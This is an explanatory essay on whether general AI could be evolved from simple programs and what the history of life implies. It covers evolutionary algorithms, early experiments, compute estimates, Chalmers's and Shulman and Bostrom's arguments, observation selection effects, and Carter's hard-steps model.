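# Evolving general AI from simple programs, and what biological evolution can tell us about it

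## What does it mean to evolve a mind in a computer?

Natural selection produced human minds without a plan. Since about 1950, some researchers have thought that a similar process could produce minds inside a computer. A programmer would start with very simple programs, copy them with small changes, keep the copies that do best on some test, and repeat this for as long as it takes. The goal is general AI, roughly a machine at least as smart as a human. Nobody has built one this way. Judging whether anybody could, and how much computing it would take, depends partly on computer science and partly on the history of life on Earth over several billion years.

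### The loop

The method is called an evolutionary algorithm, and it searches for better candidates by changing a population of them over repeated rounds. In each round, the computer scores every candidate with a rule or test called the fitness function. It then picks the higher scorers as parents, which is called selection. Next, it copies the parents and makes small changes to the copies, usually at random, which is called variation. The copies become the next generation, and the process repeats.

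A toy example of evolution in a computer starts with a population of four strings of eight bits, each scored by the number of 1s it contains. In each round, the computer makes two copies of each of the two highest-scoring strings, flips one randomly chosen bit in each copy, and discards all the old strings.

| Generation | Strings, with scores | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10011010 (4), 01000101 (3), 00110000 (2), 00000100 (1) | 2.5 | 4 |
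| 2 | 11011010 (5), 11000101 (4), 10010010 (3), 01000001 (2) | 3.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 11011011 (6), 11100101 (5), 11000111 (5), 11001010 (4) | 5.0 | 6 |

Three of the eight random flips in this run made a string worse. This does little harm because the worse copies mostly leave no descendants, and the mean score still doubles in two rounds.

Many versions add recombination, in which a child takes part of its string from each of two parents. Here, joining the first three bits of 11100101 to the last five of 11011011 gives 11111011, which scores 7. The parents score 5 and 6.

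There are only 256 possible eight-bit strings, so guessing would do nearly as well, but there are about 10^30 hundred-bit strings, and guessing among those is hopeless. Even so, a simple search that keeps one string, flips one random bit at a time and accepts the flip if the score rises needs only about 450 tries on average. If k bits are still wrong, a random flip fixes one of them with probability k/100, so the expected wait is 100/k tries. A random string starts with about 50 wrong bits, so the expected total is 100/50 + 100/49 + ... + 100/1, or roughly 450.

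All of that speed comes from the fitness function, which here rewards every small improvement. If a string instead scored 1 when all hundred bits were right and 0 otherwise, all wrong strings would score the same, so selection couldn't favor the closer ones. The algorithm could only guess until it found the right string.

Evolution has a harder time when every small change lowers the score, even though a larger change would raise it. Suppose two bits of the string score 2 points as 00, 1 point as 01 or 10, and 3 points as 11. In a population where every string has 00, selection will remove copies with only one of these bits flipped, so reaching 11 requires both flips in the same copy. If each bit flips with a probability of one in a hundred, a given pair flips together about once in 10,000 copies and a given triple about once in a million. Much of the later argument about how hard it was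 for evolution to reach intelligence depends on how often life faced steps that required several changes at once.

### What varies, and what a person can choose

Bit strings are the simplest thing to evolve, and they can represent anything with parts that are either present or absent. Other searches evolve the code of a program by swapping or rewriting instructions. Still others evolve neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units, with numbers called weights that set how strongly each unit affects the next. A search can vary the weights alone, the wiring, or the learning rule, which is how the network changes its own weights with experience. If the search varies the learning rule, the network it selects still has to learn, as a newborn animal does.

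Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed combining several of these approaches in an "AI-generating algorithm", which would search over network structures and learning algorithms while also generating the environments in which the networks learn. He thought generating the environments was the hardest of the three parts and the least studied. He argued for automating this much because learned components have tended to replace hand-designed ones in the history of the field. In computer vision, for example, researchers first programmed the whole system by hand. They then designed only the visual features by hand and let the machine learn how to use them, and from about 2012 they let it learn everything, with better results.

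Whatever varies, a designer has four places to intervene:

- **The start.** The first population can be random instructions, or it can be programs that already do something useful.
- **The variation.** Changes can be blind flips, or they can move whole working pieces of a program around, or follow an engineer's guess about what went wrong.
- **The environment.** This is the world the candidates act in: a maze, a set of mathematics problems, a simulated sea full of other candidates.
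- **The fitness function.** A designer can reward survival, or reward something closer to thinking, such as solving a new problem quickly.

Guided evolution is evolutionary search in which people use one or more of these to favour intelligence. Nobody guided evolution in nature. An organism's score was, in effect, the number of descendants it left, so intelligence spread only where it increased that number.

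The phrase "simple programs" refers to the starting programs, which are short and contain none of the skills that the search is meant to find. It does not cover the other three choices. Someone who starts with random code may also have spent years building a rich artificial world and a finely graded test, in which case a good part of the design work went into those. In the bit-string example, the start was random, but the scoring rule contained the full answer.

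### Early attempts

Alan Turing had the idea before there were computers capable of testing it. In a 1948 report, published only after his death, he described a "genetical or evolutionary search" for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. Turing (1950) gave a practical reason for wanting such a method. He guessed that a machine able to carry on a typed conversation would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of program and data. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing, so he thought a faster method was desirable.

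Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that the child brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Since nobody would write a good child machine on the first attempt, the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution: the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection.

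Turing expected this to go faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter can measure it sooner. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. In the terms used above, Turing proposed guiding the fitness function, the variation and, by educating the machine, the environment. He left open whether the child machine should start as simple as possible or with a complete system of logical inference built in.

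Turing also pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only by scoring, through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing each word, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted a second channel through which the teacher could give instructions in some language. He taught a child machine a few things, but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

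According to Taylor, Dorin and Korb in *Digital Genesis*, Nils Aall Barricelli began the first substantial experiments with evolution on a computer at Princeton in 1953. He reported them in 1954 in an Italian paper, translated into English as *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026). He reasoned that Darwin's principle is purely statistical, so it should apply to anything that reproduces and undergoes hereditary changes, including numbers. In an account on the Institute for Advanced Study's page *Nils A. Barricelli*, the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled that species, parasites and predators arose spontaneously in these experiments, on a machine with four kilobytes of memory (about two pages of plain text).

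Barricelli's main conclusion, though, was that reproduction, mutation and selection were not enough to start an evolutionary process like the biological one, and that conclusion has held up. He needed at least one further ingredient, and he got more promising behaviour when he redesigned the environment by writing reproduction rules that required numbers to associate with one another to reproduce.

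The first serious attempt to have a computer write its own programs went worse. In 1958 R. M. Friedberg described a scheme that assembled random 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer, ran them, and recorded whether they succeeded. Each success made the same instructions more likely to appear again in the same places. The scheme only loosely resembled the loop above, because it credited single instructions and kept no population of whole programs. One task was to compute the AND of two bits, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The machine learned some tasks of this sort, but it took about a thousand times longer than random guessing would have.

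Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, made various changes, compared their machines with others that lacked the scoring mechanism, and concluded that grading individual instructions can help. That conclusion is generous, because even after the changes, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine did slightly worse than chance. The problem is the two-bit trap on a larger scale. An instruction in a working program is useful only together with its neighbours, so a score for a single instruction is not very informative, and changing one instruction at a time rarely leads from one working program to a better one. They succeeded when they split a problem into parts and solved the parts in order, but they did not need the scoring for that.

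According to Taylor and colleagues, most people who used evolution on computers from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s used it for optimisation, to find good settings for some well-defined problem. John Holland of the University of Michigan gave this work its best-known form, the genetic algorithm, which he set out in a 1975 book. His candidates were strings, like those in the table, and recombination was central to his method. He argued that short stretches of string which tend to raise the score will spread through the population, and that recombination can then bring together good stretches from different parents. This works when the problem breaks up into such stretches, which is not guaranteed.

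In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) brought evolution into the debate about AI as evidence about how hard the engineering problem is, rather than as a way to breed programs. He pointed out that octopuses and squid evolved large brains and imaging eyes independently of the vertebrates, and that birds do well at kinds of learning that depend on the cerebral cortex in mammals, using other parts of the brain. If blind trial and error had arrived at intelligence several times, he argued, engineers should have "great confidence" of getting there too, and soon. He compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

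He argued that AI needed about a million times more computing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that the ideas of the day might fall short of human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It adds that existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well.

### Counting computation

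To judge whether a search is feasible, we need to measure how much computation it requires. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and we count FLOP to measure the total amount of computation. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^9 is three orders of magnitude more than 10^6.

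Moravec's comparison of the human visual system with a computer shows that even very rough estimates of this kind can be useful. He estimated that the visual system applies 10,000 simple operations to a million-point image every second. A PDP-10, a standard research computer of the time, needed 160 seconds to perform one of these operations on such an image, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. He reduced this factor by an order of magnitude because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of the image, and rounded the result to 100,000.

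For comparison, outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest training runs since have passed 10^26. A single chip running continuously at 10^15 FLOP/s would take more than 600 years to do the GPT-4 run. Developers finish in months by using many thousands of chips at once.

The computation an evolutionary search needs is the number of candidates it scores times the computation needed to score each one. In the hundred-bit example, that is 450 tries at about a hundred additions each, or 45,000 operations, which is very little for a computer. Both factors are much larger for a mind. The search may take a great many generations, and testing a candidate brain may require running it through something like a lifetime. Ajeya Cotra's evolution anchor, a widely discussed estimate of the computation done by all the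 animal nervous systems in our evolutionary past, is about 10^41 FLOP, some fifteen orders of magnitude more than a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

### Possible and practical

People who appeal to evolution may be claiming that AI is possible, because an unintelligent process has already produced intelligence out of ordinary matter, or that running such a process again on computers is a sensible way to get AI. Clune makes both claims but treats them separately. He writes that a search that learns as much as possible is "the only approach that we are certain can work", since it already has. But natural evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation", and he leaves open whether researchers can find an abstraction of it that can run on the computers of the coming years. He thought this route was somewhat more likely than hand-building to reach general AI first, but said he was very uncertain.

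A person can accept either claim without the other. Moravec held that evolution shows machine intelligence to be within reach, but he expected to achieve it through faster computers and ordinary programming. Similarly, birds prove that flight is possible, but people designed aeroplanes rather than evolving them. Conversely, an engineer might find evolutionary search useful for designing learning rules but think that the history of life on Earth provides very little evidence about how hard minds are to make, since any observer must look back on a history in which minds appeared.

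## Does the evolution of human minds show that engineers can build one?

Several philosophers and engineers have argued that because evolution produced human minds, people will be able to build a mind too, perhaps quite soon. This is a much stronger claim than that AI is possible, and most of the disagreement is about the extra premises it needs.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its shortest form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human, and argued roughly as follows:

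1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did this, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops us from using our abilities.

"Before long" means within centuries, whereas many enthusiasts at the time predicted decades. The things that might stop us are disasters, lack of interest, and a deliberate decision to prevent AI.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true. Chalmers supports premise 2 by pointing out that evolution has no intelligence or foresight. He thinks that if such a process can make something, people who plan ahead should in principle be able to make it much faster.

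He also lists some ways to resist the argument. Evolution may have had supernatural help, relied on something nonmechanical, gone through a history too complicated for anyone to reproduce, or been enormously lucky. He responds by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. Someone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck must then reject premise 1, and premise 2 becomes easier to accept.

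The added words make it clearer where people disagree, but they don't give anyone a new reason to accept the conclusion. Hardly any biologist would dispute premise 1 as originally worded. The new wording also implies that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, and we can't check that just by observing that humans exist.

The word "mechanically" is a smaller problem. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers thinks Penrose is wrong, but adds that even if he were right, engineers could build machines that use the same processes. That is a fair answer if the question is whether engineers can build a mind by some means, but it doesn't help someone who wants to evolve one as a program on an ordinary computer.

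Apart from luck, the best objection to premise 2 came from the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, in a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the symposium, Plotnitsky denies that we can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as we like. If evolution needed a great deal of complexity to reach intelligence, perhaps no artificial process could match it within a few centuries.

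In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers argues that engineers don't have to reproduce the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that led to the brain, a history he admits is far more complex than the brain itself. They need only a process that also produces an intelligent system, and it may take quite a different route. He has no decisive argument that a simple enough process exists, but he would be surprised if it didn't.

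This reply is correct but incomplete. The more an artificial process differs from natural evolution, the less evidence natural evolution's success provides that it will work, but making the process more similar means including more complexity. Chalmers needs a process similar enough to natural evolution for the evidence to apply and simple enough to run, and the existence of humans doesn't show that there is one.

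Other commentators thought that AI would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that builders could give it a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems. This seems correct, although it means more engineering work. He eventually gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" because he took the worries about complexity and luck seriously, and he relied mainly on the prospect of simulating a human brain in detail.

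### Two routes from evolution to AI

Premise 2 doesn't specify how people would produce AI, so *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two arguments that share a starting point.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same. |
| No great luck | So human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce. | The same. |
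| The link to AI | What is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers, and they will probably do it before too long. | Before long, computers will be fast enough to apply as much selection as nature did, on a human timescale. |
| Conclusion | Engineers will build human-level AI before long, by some method. | Engineers will get human-level AI before long by running evolutionary algorithms. |

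"Non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life evolve intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom accept that human intelligence evolved, but do not think this shows that its evolution was non-hard. Any observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, so evidence about how hard it was has to come from the details of life's history.

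Under the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers would need to understand very little about how a mind works, because selection would produce the design. But they would need an enormous amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even another century of steady improvement in computers would not be enough to match evolution neuron for neuron. The premise therefore depends on how much computation a more efficient search could save, and they found no good way to estimate that.

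Engineers would also need a test and an environment that favour intelligence, because matching the total amount of selection in nature would not be enough. The ancestors of oak trees went through as many years of selection as ours did, and they did not become intelligent.

Shulman and Bostrom say that without an estimate of the savings, one has to rely instead on the argument from problem difficulty. That argument doesn't depend on a figure for computing power or on engineers using a particular method, but it does require a premise about how good engineers are.

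Engineers could also take a middle course and retrace evolution's steps by hand. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* points out that natural intelligence developed in small steps through a chain of viable organisms, and proposes that robots could do the same as computers improve, without any great theory of how the mind works. Such robots would not need human-scale brainpower to be useful. But each robot would have to be worth buying, while the animals only had to survive and reproduce, so some steps that worked for animals may have no marketable equivalent in robots.

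### How good are engineers?

Moravec tried to supply the premise about engineers in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote in 1976 and revised in 1978. There he added a principle that his earlier essay lacked, that if something evolved naturally, then designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He had earlier expected success "in short order", but now expected it to take about as long as other technologies had.

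His reason was that biological evolution and human technology are essentially the same process. Both try many possibilities, keep the best, and combine successes from different lines of work. In both, the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts. Suppose a device has 20 parts and each part comes in ten varieties. Testing every combination would take 10^20 trials. If a designer can instead perfect five four-part subassemblies separately, that takes 5 × 10^4, or 50,000, trials, plus some more to fit the subassemblies together.

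Moravec thought that evolution had worked in stages, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. If so, the problem of making a mind breaks up into manageable pieces, and engineers can benefit from that too. This is the best part of his case because it concerns the problem itself rather than the talent of whoever is solving it.

But it only works if a designer can tell whether a subassembly is any good before the whole device exists. In nature, every intermediate stage was tested because it was part of an animal that had to survive. Engineers have to invent their own tests, and they may not recognise the right pieces. Moravec also stated the converse of his principle, that we should not expect to find anything in biology that our technology cannot build. Taken literally, this was false when he wrote it, since nobody in 1978 could have built a housefly.

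*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* remarks that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". Natural selection can only reach a design through a series of viable ancestors, while an engineer can start from scratch. Engineers therefore have more designs to choose from, although we can't infer from this how quickly they will find a good one.

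The evolutionary argument depends on the premise that engineers can solve whatever evolution can solve without much luck. Shulman and Bostrom warn that it is easy to support this premise in a circular way. Someone who expects engineers to find clever tricks even for problems that are extremely difficult for evolution already expects them to build AI, so the argument adds nothing. Someone less optimistic needs a reason from outside the argument to accept the premise.

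Suppose three people study the history of life, and each goes from 50% to 80% confident that intelligence was not hard to evolve. They differ only in how capable they think engineers are.

| View of engineers | Chance they build AI if evolution was non-hard | Chance if evolution was hard | Overall chance before | Overall chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can solve almost anything | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 94% |
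| They will probably fail either way | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 9% |
| They struggle where evolution struggles | 90% | 20% | 55% | 76% |

The change in the overall chance is the change in confidence about evolution (0.3) times the difference between the two conditional chances. That difference is only 0.05 for the optimist and the pessimist, so their estimates barely change. The evidence from evolution has a large effect only on the estimate of the person who already believes that much the same problems are hard for engineers and for evolution.

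One could test that belief by comparing evolved and engineered solutions to the same problems. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes such a project in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, but it reports no results across problems. Flight is the case people have examined most closely.

### The comparison with flight

Moravec's comparison is good evidence about what is possible but poor evidence about timing. Birds showed that physics allows flight, but people watched them for thousands of years before building flying machines. A Roman philosopher could have argued, as Chalmers does, that nature produced flying animals without foresight and that people would therefore build flying machines within centuries, and he would have been wrong by more than a thousand years.

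Moravec argues that people needed a light, powerful engine to fly. Flight without one is "heartbreakingly difficult", he writes, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Once engineers had such an engine, they could begin with crude aeroplanes and improve the wings as they gained experience. He expected faster computers to help AI in the same way, by letting researchers begin with inefficient brute-force programs and refine them later.

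More power helped aeroplanes because people already had a rough idea of what to attach the engine to. Moravec claimed that researchers likewise knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. Birds provide no evidence for that claim, which the comments from McCarthy's files call "simply false".

Flight is a more helpful comparison when it comes to method. Engineers built aeroplanes without breeding them, and the successful ones had fixed wings and a separate engine instead of flapping wings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* illustrates this with an imaginary sceptic about flying machines, who says that we still don't understand how birds soar or keep from crashing, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce them. The sceptic suggests that engineers may have to work the same way, adjusting their blueprints after each generation of crashed machines.

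Engineers built aeroplanes without first solving every puzzle about birds and without billions of generations, so the amount of searching that evolution did is not a minimum for engineers. This is probably the most useful lesson of the comparison, and it counts against pessimists who treat the computation needed to rerun evolution as the computation needed to build AI. It doesn't show that every problem has such a shortcut.

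Engineers worked out how to build flying machines partly because a few physical laws determine what will fly, and they could test those laws on models and gliders. Aeroplanes came to follow some of the same rules as birds. Inside Science reports that larger aeroplanes are faster and have a longer range, and that engine mass increases with body size much as the mass of the muscles, heart and lungs does in birds. Nobody knows whether laws as simple as these govern intelligence.

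It is also hard to tell whether engineers have outdone evolution at flight, because the result can depend on the measure. AI Impacts (2020) compared the energy efficiency of animals and aircraft on two measures. On mass multiplied by distance per unit of energy, a Boeing 747-400 does about fifteen times better than the Wright Flyer, the Wright brothers' first powered aeroplane. On distance per unit of energy alone, it does about sixty times worse, because it is so heavy.

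According to the AI Impacts page, updated in 2022, engineers did better than evolution on the measure that includes mass. The editor's summary was "Evolution mostly won", in *flights of wonder*, a post announcing the last page of the investigation. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* cautions that neither side optimised purely for these measures. Some of the aircraft had to carry a person, and an albatross uses its body for many things besides flying.

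Human-level AI, which Shulman and Bostrom define as systems that match or exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains of interest, is a broader target than flight. Aeroplanes overtook birds in speed and load within a few decades, but no aeroplane can also land on a twig, find its own food and raise chicks. If AI resembles flight, we should expect machines to surpass people on some measures long before they match people on all of them.

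Flight has also evolved more often than human-level intelligence. *Skeptic* magazine lists four groups of animals in which it evolved separately: insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Flight therefore probably did not need extraordinary luck to evolve. As far as we know, human-level intelligence has evolved only once, in our own species, and we could not be asking how likely that was if it had not happened.

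## Was the evolution of intelligence likely, or a stroke of luck?

Human minds could be the normal result of a few billion years of evolution on a planet like Earth, or they could be a fluke that happened almost nowhere else. We can't tell which from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difficulty with two extreme scenarios. In the "non-hard" case, most planets with life produce something like us. In the other, workable designs for intelligence are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

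Whether intelligence evolves on many planets or almost none, biologists who study the history of their own planet will always find that it evolved there, because the planets where it didn't have no biologists. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody can observe a world that contains no observers. It is like trying to work out the odds of a lottery by interviewing only the winners, who all bought a winning ticket whether the odds were one in ten or one in a billion.

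In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet where no animal had sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't absurdly hard to evolve. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers have sonar. Finding it on our planet makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis. The same calculation fails for intelligence, because every planet with observers has it, however hard it is to evolve.

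The effect also hides any luck in the things that intelligence depended on. The origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems and even the layout of the Solar System may have been flukes, and we would still find all of them in our past.

### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and the two leading proposals give very different answers. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in some reference class, such as humans or intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do.

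Shulman and Bostrom compare them with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, and on tails he creates a thousand. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and you discover that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

With SSA alone, you start by giving heads and tails equal chances. If the coin landed heads, everyone's room number is ten or lower, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred has a number that low. Your low number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

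With SIA added, you start by favouring tails 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number then multiplies the odds of heads by 100. The two effects cancel out, so you end up thinking heads and tails are equally likely.

The two scenarios about intelligence can be treated like the two sides of the coin. If you use SSA with evolved intelligent beings as your reference class, your existence isn't evidence for either scenario, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. If you use SIA, your existence strongly favours the easy scenario, because it produces about 10^1000 times as many civilisations as the hard one. Even if all your other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, you would still favour the easy one by 10^976 to 1.

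The details are a little less extreme, because SIA favours hypotheses with many observers in exactly our situation. We live on a planet where intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would have such a long history behind them. SIA therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence evolves slowly but fairly reliably. It also tends to favour explaining the lack of visible aliens by something that happens after intelligence evolves, such as civilisations destroying themselves or finding interstellar travel impossible, because such explanations allow many more observers like us.

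Many people are troubled by how strong these conclusions are. SIA seems to settle a question about the history of life before anyone has looked at the fossil evidence, and hardly any such evidence could change the answer. Shulman and Bostrom mention an even stranger implication. If you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. Shulman describes this sort of thing as "counterintuitive bullet-biting".

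SSA also has odd implications. If we number people by order of birth instead of by room, the calculation that favoured heads favours a small total number of humans, so our early place in the order is a reason to expect humanity to end soon. This is the Doomsday Argument, and several philosophers have proposed SIA to escape it. SSA's results also depend on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin example includes only people who know they have low room numbers, SSA leaves the probability of heads at one half.

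Nobody has settled this dispute. It matters for AI because both versions of the evolutionary argument need the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Someone who accepts SIA can take that premise as nearly certain, while someone who uses SSA without SIA needs biological evidence for it.

### Clever animals

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages, is therefore a much better source of evidence than our own ancestry.

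The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. It was also an ancestor of earthworms. Yet octopuses evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, signal visually and use tools. Crows and ravens, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves and deceive one another to protect their food stores. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food, without training. Elephants split from our lineage about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks them with the non-human great apes, based on their tool use, number sense, empathy and success in the mirror test.

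These animals rule out some of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it took extraordinary luck. They assign 20 percentage points to luck before the first nervous systems, 15 to luck between those and crow-level brains, and 15 to luck between crow-level and human-level brains. If convergence eliminates the middle possibility, 35 of the remaining 85 points still involve extraordinary luck, so its probability falls only from 50% to 41%.

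One reason for caution is that the animals aren't completely independent examples. They all inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and according to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. Even traits with many separate origins, such as eyes, can depend on a shared inheritance. Humans, octopuses and fruit flies have very different eyes, but all of these eyes use proteins called opsins and rely on some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of early neurons might likewise have been both essential to later intelligence and extremely unlikely.

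A shared environment can have the same effect. If the asteroid impact that killed the large dinosaurs cleared the way for brainy birds and mammals, crows and elephants benefited from the same accident.

Recent work on brain development helps with part of this worry. Birds and mammals both process sights and sounds in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which includes the neocortex in mammals. Biologists have argued for decades over whether both groups inherited these similar circuits from a common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared chicks, geckos and mice by dating when their neurons formed and measuring which genes were active in them. They found that the neurons in equivalent circuits form at different times and in different regions of the developing brain, which suggests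 that the circuits evolved separately. The neuroscientist Fernando García-Moreno said of this study and a companion paper in *Science* that "most excitatory neurons have evolved in new and different ways in each species", in a statement from the Basque research centre Achucarro.

Birds and mammals may have inherited some brain features from a common ancestor rather than evolving them separately. Labroots (2025) reports that some bird neurons have patterns of gene activity similar to those in the mammalian hippocampus and claustrum, so these cell types may be very old. A study of turtles and geckos, *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026), also describes several regions whose organisation probably goes back to the common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals. The circuits that evolved separately are sensory.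 According to the review *Conscious birds* (2025), birds have layers and columns like those of the mammalian cortex only in their sensory areas.

The studies therefore make it less likely that crows are clever because they inherited the beginnings of a mammal-like cortex. They don't show whether neurons evolved by luck, since birds and mammals both inherited them from a common ancestor. They also don't explain how a crow invents a hook.

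Animal intelligence may also fail to scale up. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with chess programs, which outplay people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. An octopus brain may work well for an octopus but have no easy path to anything better. In that case, we can't learn much from its separate evolution about how hard it is to evolve a human mind.

The fact that no other species, such as crows or elephants, has reached human-level intelligence is weak evidence either way about how easily it evolves, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, and every other species of early human is gone. Most civilisations might therefore find themselves alone on their planets even if intelligence is easy to evolve.

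Shulman thinks the animal evidence leaves three main possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor. There may be a hard step between crows or monkeys and humans. Or the common ancestor may have had an unusually extensible type of brain, which we find in our past only because we could not have evolved without it.

### What the dates can tell us

The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our arrival that intelligence was unlikely to evolve. He first made the argument in 1983 and updated it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion years left before the brightening Sun makes it uninhabitable. Humans therefore appeared about four-fifths of the way through a 5.6-billion-year window.

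Carter asked how long intelligence would typically take to evolve on a planet like ours if there were no time limit. If it typically took much less time than the planet's habitable period, we should probably have appeared much earlier. It would be a strange coincidence if it took about as long as the habitable period, because the pace of biological evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star. So Carter concluded that it typically takes much longer. On most such planets, intelligence would then not evolve before the habitable period ended, and on the few where it did, it would tend to appear late.

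This argument relies heavily on the initial assumption that almost any timescale was possible, but it does give some evidence that intelligence was not very easy to evolve. Shulman points out that if humans had appeared in the first 1% of the window, we would have good reason to think that intelligence was easy to evolve. Our later appearance must therefore be at least slight evidence against that.

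Carter's more useful result concerns the number of lucky steps. A hard step is an evolutionary innovation whose expected waiting time is longer than the period in which its planet is habitable. Suppose that each hard step has a constant chance λ of happening per year once the previous step is in place. Over a time t that is much shorter than 1/λ, the chance that the step happens is about λt. The chance that n such steps all happen in the right order by time t is then about

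λ₁ × λ₂ × ... × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The n! is there because only one of the n! possible orders will do. Now consider only the planets that complete all the steps before their habitable period T ends. To find the share of these that had already finished by time t, we divide the expression above by the same expression with T in place of t. The λs and the n! cancel, which leaves

(t/T)ⁿ

The average finishing time on the successful planets is n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Using 5.6 billion years for T and 4.5 billion for t gives these figures:

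| Number of hard steps | Average finishing time on successful planets (billions of years) | Chance of finishing by 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 65% |
| 4 | 4.5 | 42% |
| 7 | 4.9 | 22% |
| 10 | 5.1 | 11% |
| 20 | 5.3 | 1% |
| 100 | 5.5 | 3 in 10 billion |

The economist Robin Hanson (1998) used the same kind of model in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* and got 21% for seven steps. Shulman treats seven as a rough upper limit, but it isn't strict, because events with a one-in-five chance are common.

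Carter originally set the limit at only one or two hard steps, because in 1983 he expected Earth to stay habitable for about 10 billion years, which put us near the middle of that window. When climate research shortened the window, he raised his estimate to between four and eight. His best fit to the fossil record was five, or six if life began on Mars. His candidates for the six were the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and human-level brains. Watson (2008), using a similar model, put the number below about ten, with a best guess of four.

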